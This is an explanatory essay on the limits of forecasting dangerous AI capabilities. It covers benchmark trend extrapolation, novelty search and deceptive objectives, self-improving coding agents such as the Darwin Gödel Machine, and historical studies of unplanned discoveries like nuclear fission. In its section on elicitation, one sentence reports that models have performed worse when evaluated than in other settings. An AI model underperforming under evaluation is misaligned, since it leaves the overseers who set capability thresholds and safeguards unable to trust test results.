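# Unplanned discoveries and the limits of forecasting dangerous AI capabilities

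## What does it mean to forecast a dangerous AI capability?

In writing on AI safety, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could help cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. Forecasting one means estimating when a model will first have it. Governments and AI companies want these estimates because safeguards take time to build, and because many companies have promised to strengthen theirs once a model reaches a stated level of ability.

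Some forecasters survey experts, whose answers can change quickly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and a similar survey a year later gave 2047. Language models largely drafted that review, under human direction, for the research organisation RAND. Others run prediction markets or project the growth of computing power. Benchmark-based forecasting, which extends the trend in past models' scores on standard tests, stays closest to measured performance.

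Extending a trend assumes that progress will continue much as before. Sarma and colleagues count this among the method's main limits, since forecasters cannot use it to predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The history of AI gives some reason to worry about the assumption. Engineers originally designed graphics processing units, the chips developers now use to train AI models, for computer graphics (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026, glossary). If the next important advances also come from work with other aims, forecasts based on past scores may miss the abilities that matter most for safety, though it is not obvious that they would.

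### From a score to a date

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. MMLU, for example, tests knowledge in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% when MMLU was released in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. To forecast from such scores, a forecaster plots the best score so far against time, fits a line or curve, and extends it until it crosses the score of interest. The forecast date is the point where it crosses.

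The choice of curve matters a great deal. Take an invented example in which a benchmark has 200 hacking tasks, and the best model solves 40 of them at the end of year one, 100 at the end of year two and 160 at the end of year three. A straight line fits these scores of 20%, 50% and 80% perfectly. But it rises by 30 points a year, so it reaches an impossible 110% at the end of year four.

The usual remedy is to convert each score into log-odds before drawing the line. For a score *s* between 0 and 100, the log-odds are log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. This scale has no upper or lower limit. It also spreads out the scores that bunch together near 0 and 100, which is why Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, use it to predict a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones. In the invented example the odds of success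 quadruple every year, so the log-odds also lie on a straight line:

| End of year | Odds of success | Log-odds | Score, log-odds line | Score, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | −1.39 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 (forecast) | 16 to 1 | 2.77 | 94% | 110% |
| 5 (forecast) | 64 to 1 | 4.16 | 98.5% | 140% |

Both lines pass through all three observations, so a forecaster cannot choose between them from the past scores alone. The straight line reaches 95% six months into year four, but the log-odds line reaches it more than seven months later, early in year five.

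The way benchmarks work favours the log-odds line. A model that already solves 80% of the tasks has mostly hard ones left, so the same improvement in ability raises its score by less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an S-curve, which is flat while the tasks are too hard for any model, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. Real scores over time broadly fit this shape. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted several curves to the best scores on two benchmarks. An S-curve fitted clearly better than a straight line on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, but only slightly better on MMLU.

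The fitted curves levelled off at 92% and 94% rather than 100%. Mistakes in a benchmark can keep the highest possible score below 100%, and blind guessing on four-option questions earns 25%, so a forecaster who assumes limits of 0 and 100% will make errors near both ends. Forecasting is hardest while scores are still on the low, flat part of the curve, because they contain little information about when the steep part will begin, which is a problem when the ability is dangerous.

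Benchmarks also wear out. Within one to three years, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that they tend to saturate: the leading models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Ho and colleagues get round this by stitching benchmarks together. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assume that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

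where σ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds back into a score and α sets how steeply the benchmark's scores rise. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitted to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the formula puts them all on one scale, on which the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Another way to avoid the ceiling is to measure the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. At the seven-month rate, models would go from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill a 40-hour week in about three years.

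### From training inputs to harm

A forecaster who starts from the resources used to train a model must infer its benchmark score from those resources, its real abilities from the score, and harm from those abilities. Any of these inferences can be wrong even if the others are right, so predicting when a model will reach a score is not enough to predict when it will become dangerous.

The inputs are computing power, data and algorithms. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Researchers have found regular relationships between such inputs and pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The relationship between inputs and scores on particular tests is less regular. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to the earlier part of training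 and compared them with later results. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, an S-curve overshot the later accuracy by about 11 percentage points. On Winogrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, an S-curve undershot by about 2 points and a curve based on loss overshot by about 8. A better-chosen indicator came within about 1 point, so these errors can be partly corrected.

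The Winogrande errors arose within the training of a single small model. Methods also change from one generation of models to the next. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, which follows the first stage of training, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A forecaster who counted only the computing power used in the first stage would have missed much of this improvement.

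A test score can overstate or understate a model's ability. Scores run too high when test questions have leaked into the training data. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that its training data may have included the test. Even without such leaks, a score can mislead because test conditions differ from real use. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap, and describe a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

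When an ability is dangerous, a test score that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high. A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A tester who had not tried that prompt would have recorded a failure. In experiments, models have also performed worse when being evaluated than in other settings.

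Whether a dangerous capability leads to harm also depends on people, materials and defences. Someone must want to do the damage and have access to the model. Controls on laboratory reagents might stop a biological attack even if a model had given the attacker sound instructions. Safety researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. A model's own score is a poor guide to uplift. Bengio and colleagues report one study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks, although the programmers believed they were working faster.

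The delay between ability and effect varies just as widely. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it affects society. For safety, they give the most weight to when it first exists, because a dangerous capability can do damage long before it is widely used. That is a good reason to forecast abilities as well as harms, but forecasters must then infer ability from scores, and a low score gives little reassurance that a dangerous ability is absent.

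### Why a threshold needs warning

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. It usually forms part of an if-then commitment, such as a developer's promise to tighten security and monitor use if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a policy spares developers from putting heavy safeguards on weak models, but the safeguards have to be ready by the time a model reaches the threshold. Suppose that a company sets its threshold at 95% on the invented hacking benchmark, and that the necessary security takes nine months to build. At the end of year three, the log-odds line puts the threshold more than thirteen months away, which is enough time. But if a new method then brings a year's worth of extra progress at once, the company has only about six weeks. A policy can partly guard against this by keeping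 a safety margin between a model's measured ability and the threshold, but choosing the size of the margin requires forecasting how far ability might move before the next test.

### Unplanned, unpredicted and abrupt

It is tempting to describe the new method in that example simply as a surprise. The word covers three different properties.

An advance is *unplanned* if nobody aimed at it. This is a fact about the intentions of the people whose work led there.

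A capability is *unpredicted* if nobody gave it a fair probability beforehand. A fair probability can be 50% or lower, so forecasters who gave an event a 30% chance have not failed when it happens. Whether a capability was predicted depends largely on whether anyone asked if it would emerge.

A capability is *abrupt* if it breaks a measured trend, either by a jump or by a lasting change of slope. A jump far above the earlier trend is a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years that the same progress would have taken at the old rate. In the invented example, a score of 98.5% at the end of year four would be a year early, even though it is less than five points above the forecast.

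An advance can be unplanned, unpredicted or abrupt without being all three. If a developer trains a model to write tidier code, finds that it has also become good at hacking, and sees it score 94% at the end of year four as forecasters expected, the advance is unplanned but neither unpredicted nor abrupt. If a company secretly pursues an ability and reaches it on schedule, the advance is planned but may surprise every outside forecaster. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought an abrupt advance in fields that developers had targeted. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no break on the fourth.

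Writers on AI often conflate these properties. Bengio and colleagues describe "emergent capabilities" both as sudden jumps and as abilities that arise unexpectedly and are hard to predict. Suddenness can also depend on the measure. Some research cited by Sarma and colleagues found that apparent jumps became smooth improvement when researchers replaced right-or-wrong marking with a finer score.

If nobody planned an advance, does it follow that nobody could have predicted it, or that it will break the trend? There is a plausible argument for both. Forecasters learn what is coming largely from what developers say they are working on, and a method that nobody sought cannot have shaped the earlier trend. The opposing argument is statistical. An insurer cannot name next year's accidents but can estimate their number. Similarly, if unplanned advances have always arrived at a fairly steady rate,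 past scores already include their effect, and a forecaster could predict roughly when a capability will arrive without knowing which discoveries will lead to it.

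## Why can aiming at a goal miss the steps that lead to it?

Research on search algorithms offers one reason to expect that important advances will be unplanned. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that people who steer by measured progress towards an ambitious goal become less likely to reach it. They reason that a discovery's stepping stones, the earlier discoveries it depends on, often appear unrelated to it (opening chapter, *Questioning Objectives*). Vacuum tubes, for example, were used in radios before computers, and someone who wanted a computer in 1900 would have had little reason to work on radio.

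Scientists have long asked for the freedom to follow their curiosity. In *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!*, the mathematician Reuben Hersh (2015) points out that Stanley and Lehman contributed numbers to support this request. Researchers can run the same search program with and without a goal, and count how often it succeeds each way.

### How a measure of progress misleads

Their experiments use evolutionary algorithms, which create a population of candidate solutions, score each one, copy the highest scorers with small random changes, and repeat. The score, called fitness, usually measures how close a candidate comes to the goal.

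Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm that follows a score for closeness to the goal will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. (The term has nothing to do with lying.) Their simplest example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls outwards. The wearer gets free by pushing both fingers further in. A program that scored each movement by how far out the fingers had come would always reject that push.

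Selection eliminates stepping stones that score worse than their rivals, so nothing that depends on them can appear later. Programmers have several remedies, such as protecting unusual candidates from competition or occasionally accepting a worse one. Lehman and Stanley object that these methods still rely on the same score for direction and will fail if it is misleading enough. A researcher can also set a series of easier goals, but that requires knowing the stepping stones in advance.

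### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative leaves the goal out of the score altogether. Novelty search works as follows:

1. The researcher decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour. For a robot in a maze, the description might be the point where it stops.
2. The program tries out every candidate and records what it did.
3. It compares each behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive, which holds earlier candidates whose behaviour was new when they appeared.
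4. It calculates a novelty score, the average distance to the most similar behaviours.
5. The candidates with the highest scores reproduce, and any candidate above a set minimum also enters the archive.
6. The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

In symbols, the novelty of a candidate *x* is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μ*ᵢ*), summed from *i* = 1 to *k*,

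where μ*ᵢ* is the *i*-th nearest neighbour and the researcher chooses both *k* and the measure of distance. Suppose that *k* is 2 and that distance means the square of the straight-line distance between stopping points. A robot that stops 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. One that stops 10 and 12 units away scores (100 + 144)/2 = 122, even if it is further from the exit.

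Searching for new behaviour is quicker than trying every candidate, for two reasons. Many different candidates behave identically, so there are far fewer behaviours than candidates. The program also starts with very simple candidates and adds complexity gradually. A simulated two-legged robot can fall over in a limited number of ways, and once the search has found them, the easiest new thing for the robot to do is stay upright for a while. In Lehman and Stanley's tests, robots evolved this way walked further than robots selected for walking far.

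### The maze experiment

The main experiment used a simulated robot with six sensors for walls and four that gave the rough direction of the goal. A small neural network turned these readings into movements, and the algorithm evolved the network. The experiment used two mazes, both with dead ends close to the goal. In the harder one, the robot had to move far from the goal before it could reach it.

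Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm with the same settings and changed only how it scored robots. One version selected robots that stopped near the goal, another selected robots that stopped somewhere new, and a third assigned scores at random. Each version ran 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 trials per run.

| Basis of selection | Easier maze, runs solved | Harder maze, runs solved |
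|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Rewarding robots for getting closer to the goal solved the easier maze, but it took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 when novelty was rewarded. On the harder maze, rewarding closeness did no better than chance. The robots got stuck in dead ends, where every small change lowered their score.

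That result clearly shows that deception can happen, but it is weaker evidence about how common deception is, since the researchers designed the mazes to be deceptive. The winning method also relied on more knowledge of the goal than its name implies. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, note that researchers usually choose a description of behaviour that suits the task. For example, a robot's final position is more relevant to solving a maze than the direction it ends up facing.

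To test how much the description matters, Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal and rewarded unusual distances. The program solved the harder maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Two robots at the same distance may be on opposite sides of a wall, and their distance alone doesn't distinguish them. Similarly, two AI models could have equal benchmark scores even though only one is a step towards something new.

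### The pictures nobody could find again

Stanley and his colleagues first noticed the problem on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, chose the most appealing, and received 15 variations on them. Anyone could publish a result for others to develop further. More than 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 images over seven years, according to Stanley's slides for *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

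Some of the images looked like real things, including a car, a butterfly and a skull. The skull took 74 generations to evolve, and its ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The users who picked those ancestors liked them for their own sake.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then tried to produce such images on purpose. They used Picbreeder's own algorithm to run automatic searches for six images from the site, each as a separate target. A formula replaced the human visitor and scored candidates by how well their shades and edges matched the target. Each search ran for up to 30,000 generations of 150 candidates.

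| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful searches | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | none |

Even the successful searches produced clumsy results. The new Crescents used about 20 mathematical functions on average, compared with seven in the original, because the program had matched the target piece by piece. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better formula for comparing images with the target would not have helped. The early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, so a more accurate formula would have scored them even lower.

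However, the experiment both introduced a target and removed people, who notice symmetry and recognise objects. A cleaner test would have asked visitors to breed a skull deliberately. Woolley and Stanley report that visitors who arrived with a particular image in mind often found the site frustrating, but Stanley called this evidence anecdotal in an interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Episode 130*).

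Another difficulty is that the Skull is one picture that happened to turn up among thousands, and a second Picbreeder with no goals would probably not have produced it either. Woolley and Stanley accept that their algorithm found it only once. They say the site consistently produced interesting images of some kind. They are therefore comparing producing one chosen image with producing any of an enormous number of acceptable ones, and the second is bound to be easier.

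### Where the argument is weaker

Novelty search needs a space small enough to explore. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the harder maze, robots could leave it and always find somewhere new to stop. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting robots for closeness to the goal did no better, with 2 successful runs, but novelty search had lost its large advantage.

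Meyerson and Miikkulainen describe the same weakness more generally, noting that in a large space, novelty search can spend most of its effort in regions that will never lead anywhere useful. They see the growing number of methods that combine novelty with fitness as a strong sign that novelty alone is not usually enough for complex problems. One such method, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into bins and keeps the best candidate in each, even if it performs poorly compared with candidates in other bins.

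Human judgement can also supply the missing direction. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) let a person pick promising robots, use novelty search to generate new ones from them, or switch to ordinary goal-based selection. This combination outperformed novelty search alone by three to four times in the deceptive mazes. Woolley and Stanley reasonably warn that putting a misleading goal back into the score can bring back the deception. Still, these results support keeping some candidates that a measure of progress would throw away, not abandoning goals altogether.

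"Objectives are well and good when they are sufficiently modest," Stanley and Lehman concede in a passage of the book that Hersh quotes. Stanley explained in the interview that he meant goals about one stepping stone away, such as a company's next software upgrade. He gave curing cancer and creating AI as examples of goals that are too distant. His host, Jim Rutt, thought that entrepreneurs could plan a few steps ahead. Rutt added that by about 1940 the computer was close enough for people to finish it deliberately, under the pressure of war.

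The moon landings look like an ambitious goal that people reached by aiming at it. The blogger kingcnut (2026), in *Review Essay*, defends the book by arguing that NASA could break much of the work into engineering problems, which nobody could have done in 1865. This may well be right, but the argument risks being circular. If every ambitious goal that people achieve on purpose is judged afterwards to have been only a few steps away, no planned success can count against the thesis. Avoiding this would require a way to tell in advance how many unknown steps remain, and neither the mazes nor the pictures provide one.

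The concession also limits what the thesis implies about dangerous capabilities. Even if the early steps towards an ability come from unrelated work, developers may take the last step deliberately, at a point when outsiders can also see that the ability is close.

### An archive of AI agents

More recent work applies a mixed method to AI systems themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that gives it tools and instructions. The system rewrites the program but does not change the model. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help, but Zhang and colleagues' system uses a test instead of a proof.

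The system starts with an archive containing one simple agent. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, and a separate language model studies the parent's failures and proposes an improvement. The parent then writes the improvement into its own code, producing a new agent. The system tests this agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

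An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to *s*/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of working offspring it already has and *s* rises steeply with its benchmark score. If two agents have the same number of offspring, one that solves 50% of tasks is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves 20%. The system therefore aims at higher scores most of the time, but never rules out a weak agent completely.

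After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, up from 20%. On the whole of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed, using a 50-task sample of Polyglot:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
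| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive barely improved, but this is weak evidence about the danger of following a goal, because that version had to build on the latest agent however bad it was. Always building on the best agent is closer to choosing each step by its progress toward the goal, and it achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain on both tests. The remaining third is evidence for Stanley and Lehman's view, as is the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, which includes two agents that scored lower than their parents. This evidence is modest, since the gap on the Polyglot sample amounts to four tasks.

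The scores also rose without further training of the model. The gains came from better elicitation, such as finer editing tools and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. When Zhang and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks in the starting agent and 59.5% in the evolved agent.

Zhang and colleagues held fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Later systems change more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can modify its procedure for making modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, includes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring clades, each made up of an agent and its descendants. Scoring clades is a direct response to deception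 because an agent that performs poorly can still earn a good score through its descendants, although the search must produce some of them first.

### From unplanned to unforeseeable

Stanley and Lehman's argument is about how to find things, and their own experiments are evidence against applying it directly to forecasting. Novelty search was not directed toward the goal in the harder maze, yet it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, so a forecaster who had seen the first 20 could have predicted the rest with confidence. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues did not choose the changes their agents made, yet three runs of the full system on Polyglot produced an average score of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of only 2.3 percentage points.

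The timing was much less predictable. Successful runs in the harder maze took about 35,000 trials on average, with a standard deviation of about 30,000. Knowing that a search will eventually succeed doesn't much help someone who needs safeguards ready by a certain date.

Discoveries can come at a more regular rate when many people are searching, as accidents do across an insurer's many customers. Suppose 10,000 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of making a useful discovery in any year. They will make about 100 discoveries a year, and in roughly two years out of three the number will be between 90 and 110. With only 100 researchers, the expected number is one, and in about 37% of years there will be none.

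The calculation assumes that the discoveries are independent and similar in size, but neither assumption is safe. Picbreeder's users built on each other's images, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine a few key changes each led to a burst of further improvements. Discoveries that make others possible tend to arrive in clusters, and one very large discovery can outweigh a hundred small ones. Finding out whether real technologies nevertheless advance smoothly requires looking at the historical record.

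A steady total would also be of limited use if the danger came from one particular discovery. Picbreeder's visitors could count on finding something interesting, but not on finding the Skull. If a dangerous capability likewise depends on a single unlikely sequence of steps, a forecast of general progress would do little to predict when it will arrive. General progress is a better guide when many routes lead to the capability, as they probably do for an ability as broad as hacking.

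## How often have technologies been reached by people looking for something else?

In the 1960s, two US government agencies tried to measure how much research with no practical aim had contributed to technology, and they reached very different answers.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including nuclear missiles, a torpedo, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each one with the equipment it replaced, listed what was new, and traced the new parts back to the people who had thought of them. They documented 710 events, each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. Of these, 0.3%, or about two, came from undirected science. Nearly 95% came from people responding to a recognised defence need.

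The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the undirected research in the United States, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study traced the origins of five innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the magnetic materials in early computer memories, and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. It credited about 70% of the key events to "non-mission" research, meaning work done to understand something, without concern for its uses.

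### Why the two counts disagree

Project Hindsight's teams looked no further back than 1945, so they could count only ideas that went from first test to weapon within about 20 years. The TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. Undirected research takes longer to be put to use. By Project Hindsight's figures, basic research on an assigned problem reached a weapon after about nine years, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. The 1945 cut-off therefore excluded much of the undirected work.

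The dates in TRACES allow a rough check on how much this explains. About 70% of its non-mission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of its mission-oriented events. Suppose 70 of 100 events were non-mission and the other 30 all had the same timing as the mission-oriented ones. A 20-year limit would leave 21 non-mission events and about 19 others, so the non-mission share would fall from 70% to 53%. That is a large drop, but 53% is still far above 0.3%.

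Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Project Hindsight's teams counted only what a weapon had and its predecessor lacked, so they excluded anything the two shared, including most of the underlying physics. The final report acknowledges this limit and says it is doubtful that people who merely wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics. TRACES, by contrast, covered innovations such as the electron microscope, which had no close predecessor and drew directly on recent science.

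The two studies also defined purpose differently. TRACES classified research by the motive for doing it. Project Hindsight called research undirected only if it was not clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a mission. A physicist's research on crystals, done out of curiosity but on a contract within an air force programme, could count as non-mission in TRACES and directed in Project Hindsight. Both studies gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted the same as a minor improvement to a fuse. Each study favoured the kind of research its sponsor paid for.

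Neither headline figure quite measures how often people were looking for something else, since someone pursuing pure knowledge can find exactly what they were after and someone with a practical goal can stumble on a different invention. Other figures from Project Hindsight come closer. Only 61% of its events were aimed at the needs of a specific system, even in recent military research. More than 80% of the events were used in more than one weapon system, which suggests that many ideas ended up in weapons their originators had not been working on.

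Project Hindsight also recorded forecasting failures in planned projects, some of which depended on ideas that nobody had yet had. In at least three cases, including the Lance missile, development began after assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the dates of the events showed that these assurances were wrong. About 41% of Lance's events came after development had started. Engineers had extrapolated too optimistically from their experience, so further research became necessary.

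### Counting in medicine

Project Hindsight strengthened the case for directing research towards practical ends. "I think the time has come to zero in on the targets," President Lyndon Johnson said in 1966. Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, doubted that the project's lessons from weapons applied to medicine. In 1976 they published a study of ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease. With the help of experts, they identified the research articles essential to each advance. They judged that 41% of these articles were not clinically oriented at the time, and that 62% reported basic research.

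Counting basic research is a poor way to count research aimed at something else. If 62% of the articles were basic and only 41% lacked a clinical aim, then at least 21% were basic research by people who had a medical problem in mind. The 41% is the better measure of detours, meaning routes to an advance through work aimed at something else, though it still includes scientists who had no particular goal.

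Both percentages are also doubtful. In *From Bedside to Bench*, Grant, Green and Mason (2003) tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study in intensive care for newborn babies, and concluded that the method, as reported, was not "repeatable, reliable or valid". They then surveyed specialists to identify five important advances and used databases of scientific papers to trace the research behind them. Between 2% and 21% of that research was basic. Grant and colleagues warn against relying heavily on their own result too, because it depends on how one searches the databases and defines basic research. The time lag they found was about 17 years, so their method may have missed older work for much the same reason that Project Hindsight did.

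| Study | Cases | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 military systems, events since 1945 | 0.3% of events from undirected science |
| TRACES | 5 innovations, events since the 1850s | About 70% of events from non-mission research |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine | 41% of key articles not clinically oriented, 62% basic |
| Grant and colleagues | 5 advances in newborn intensive care | 2% to 21% of research basic |

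All these researchers started from a success and worked backwards. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024) starts from the funding instead. It compares the topics of more than 90,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health with the topics of the 1.2 million publications that followed. In 70% of the publications, a machine-learning model found at least one topic that was missing from the grant. Some official topics overlap, however, and the figure fell to 58% when an earlier version of the study, *Cross-category spillovers in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2023), grouped similar topics together.

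Grants that answered a call for research on a chosen subject were slightly more likely than others to lead to unexpected topics, so directing research does not seem to keep it on the intended subject. But these percentages count extra topic labels, which need not reflect discoveries, so they are weak evidence of how often research unexpectedly leads to something important.

### Different kinds of accident

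People use the word serendipity for discoveries that have little in common. In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2018) sorts them into four types by whether the researcher was trying to solve a particular problem, and by which problem the discovery solved. He based the types on examples from the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton, and named them after writers who had described something similar.

| Type | Was there a particular goal? | What did the discovery solve? | Example |
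|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | Yes | The intended problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat, then accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Investigators of a 1943 mustard gas accident noticed that soldiers' white blood cell counts had dropped, which led to modern chemotherapy |
| Bushian | No | An existing problem | Horace Wells saw a man under laughing gas injure his leg without feeling pain, and began using the gas as an anaesthetic |
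| Stephanian | No | A problem that arose later | Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask that cracked without scattering, and later used the idea for safety glass in cars |

The difference between Goodyear and the mustard gas investigators matters for forecasting. Nobody could have predicted the accident with the stove, but anyone who asked Goodyear would have learned that he wanted heat-resistant rubber and might get it. Nothing in the investigators' aims suggested a cancer treatment. Similarly, an outsider who watches AI developers' goals gets some warning of a dangerous capability they are trying to achieve, even if the method is a surprise, but will be looking in the wrong place if the capability comes from work on something else.

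Yaqub points out that the type can change with how much of the history one looks at. Someone who knew only about the moment at the stove might conclude that Goodyear had no goal. The type can also depend on whose purpose counts. A sugar importer set up the programme in which Constantin Fahlberg discovered the sweetener saccharin, but the research was general work on sugar and could seem undirected on its own. In TRACES and Project Hindsight, it was similarly unclear whether to count the scientists' purpose or their funders'.

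Accidental discoveries may also be less random than they look. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers more than 750 major discoveries, including every one that has won a Nobel Prize, and finds that about one in six reportedly involved a serendipitous moment. Many of these came soon after researchers first used a powerful new tool. X-rays, for instance, were discovered during work with a discharge tube, and other scientists with the same equipment could have found them.

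Forecasters can therefore watch for new research tools. They cannot know what scientists will find with a new microscope, but they can expect them to find something fairly soon. They would still struggle to predict which findings will be dangerous, and the decisive tool is much easier to identify after a discovery than before. The histories of particular dangerous discoveries give a better idea of how much warning was available.

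### Nuclear fission

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good evidence. Physicists could already break up light atoms by firing particles at them, but almost all the particles missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released. Extrapolating from these results would have led to the same conclusion.

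Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany for London, read about the speech in a newspaper and was annoyed. He soon thought of a way round the problem. If a neutron could break up an atom that then released two more neutrons, each of those could break up another atom, and the process would sustain itself. Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But several years of experiments failed to find an element that would work, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent.

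A few days earlier in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had obtained the result he needed. Since 1934, several laboratories had bombarded uranium with neutrons in the hope of making heavier elements. Hahn and Strassmann thought one of the products was radium, an element slightly lighter than uranium, and designed chemical tests to check. Yaqub quotes a 1963 *Science* article that argued the answer was certain to be important, whatever it was. The tests showed barium, whose atoms weigh little more than half as much as uranium's. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split.

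Fission could easily have been discovered sooner. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had almost certainly split uranium in 1934 but mistook the fragments for new heavy elements. That same year, the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Few physicists took her seriously, and she did not test the idea. If Fermi's group had followed it up, governments might have known about fission five years before the Second World War began, rather than about eight months. Even a forecaster with Szilard's foresight could not have predicted the date of the discovery to within a few years.

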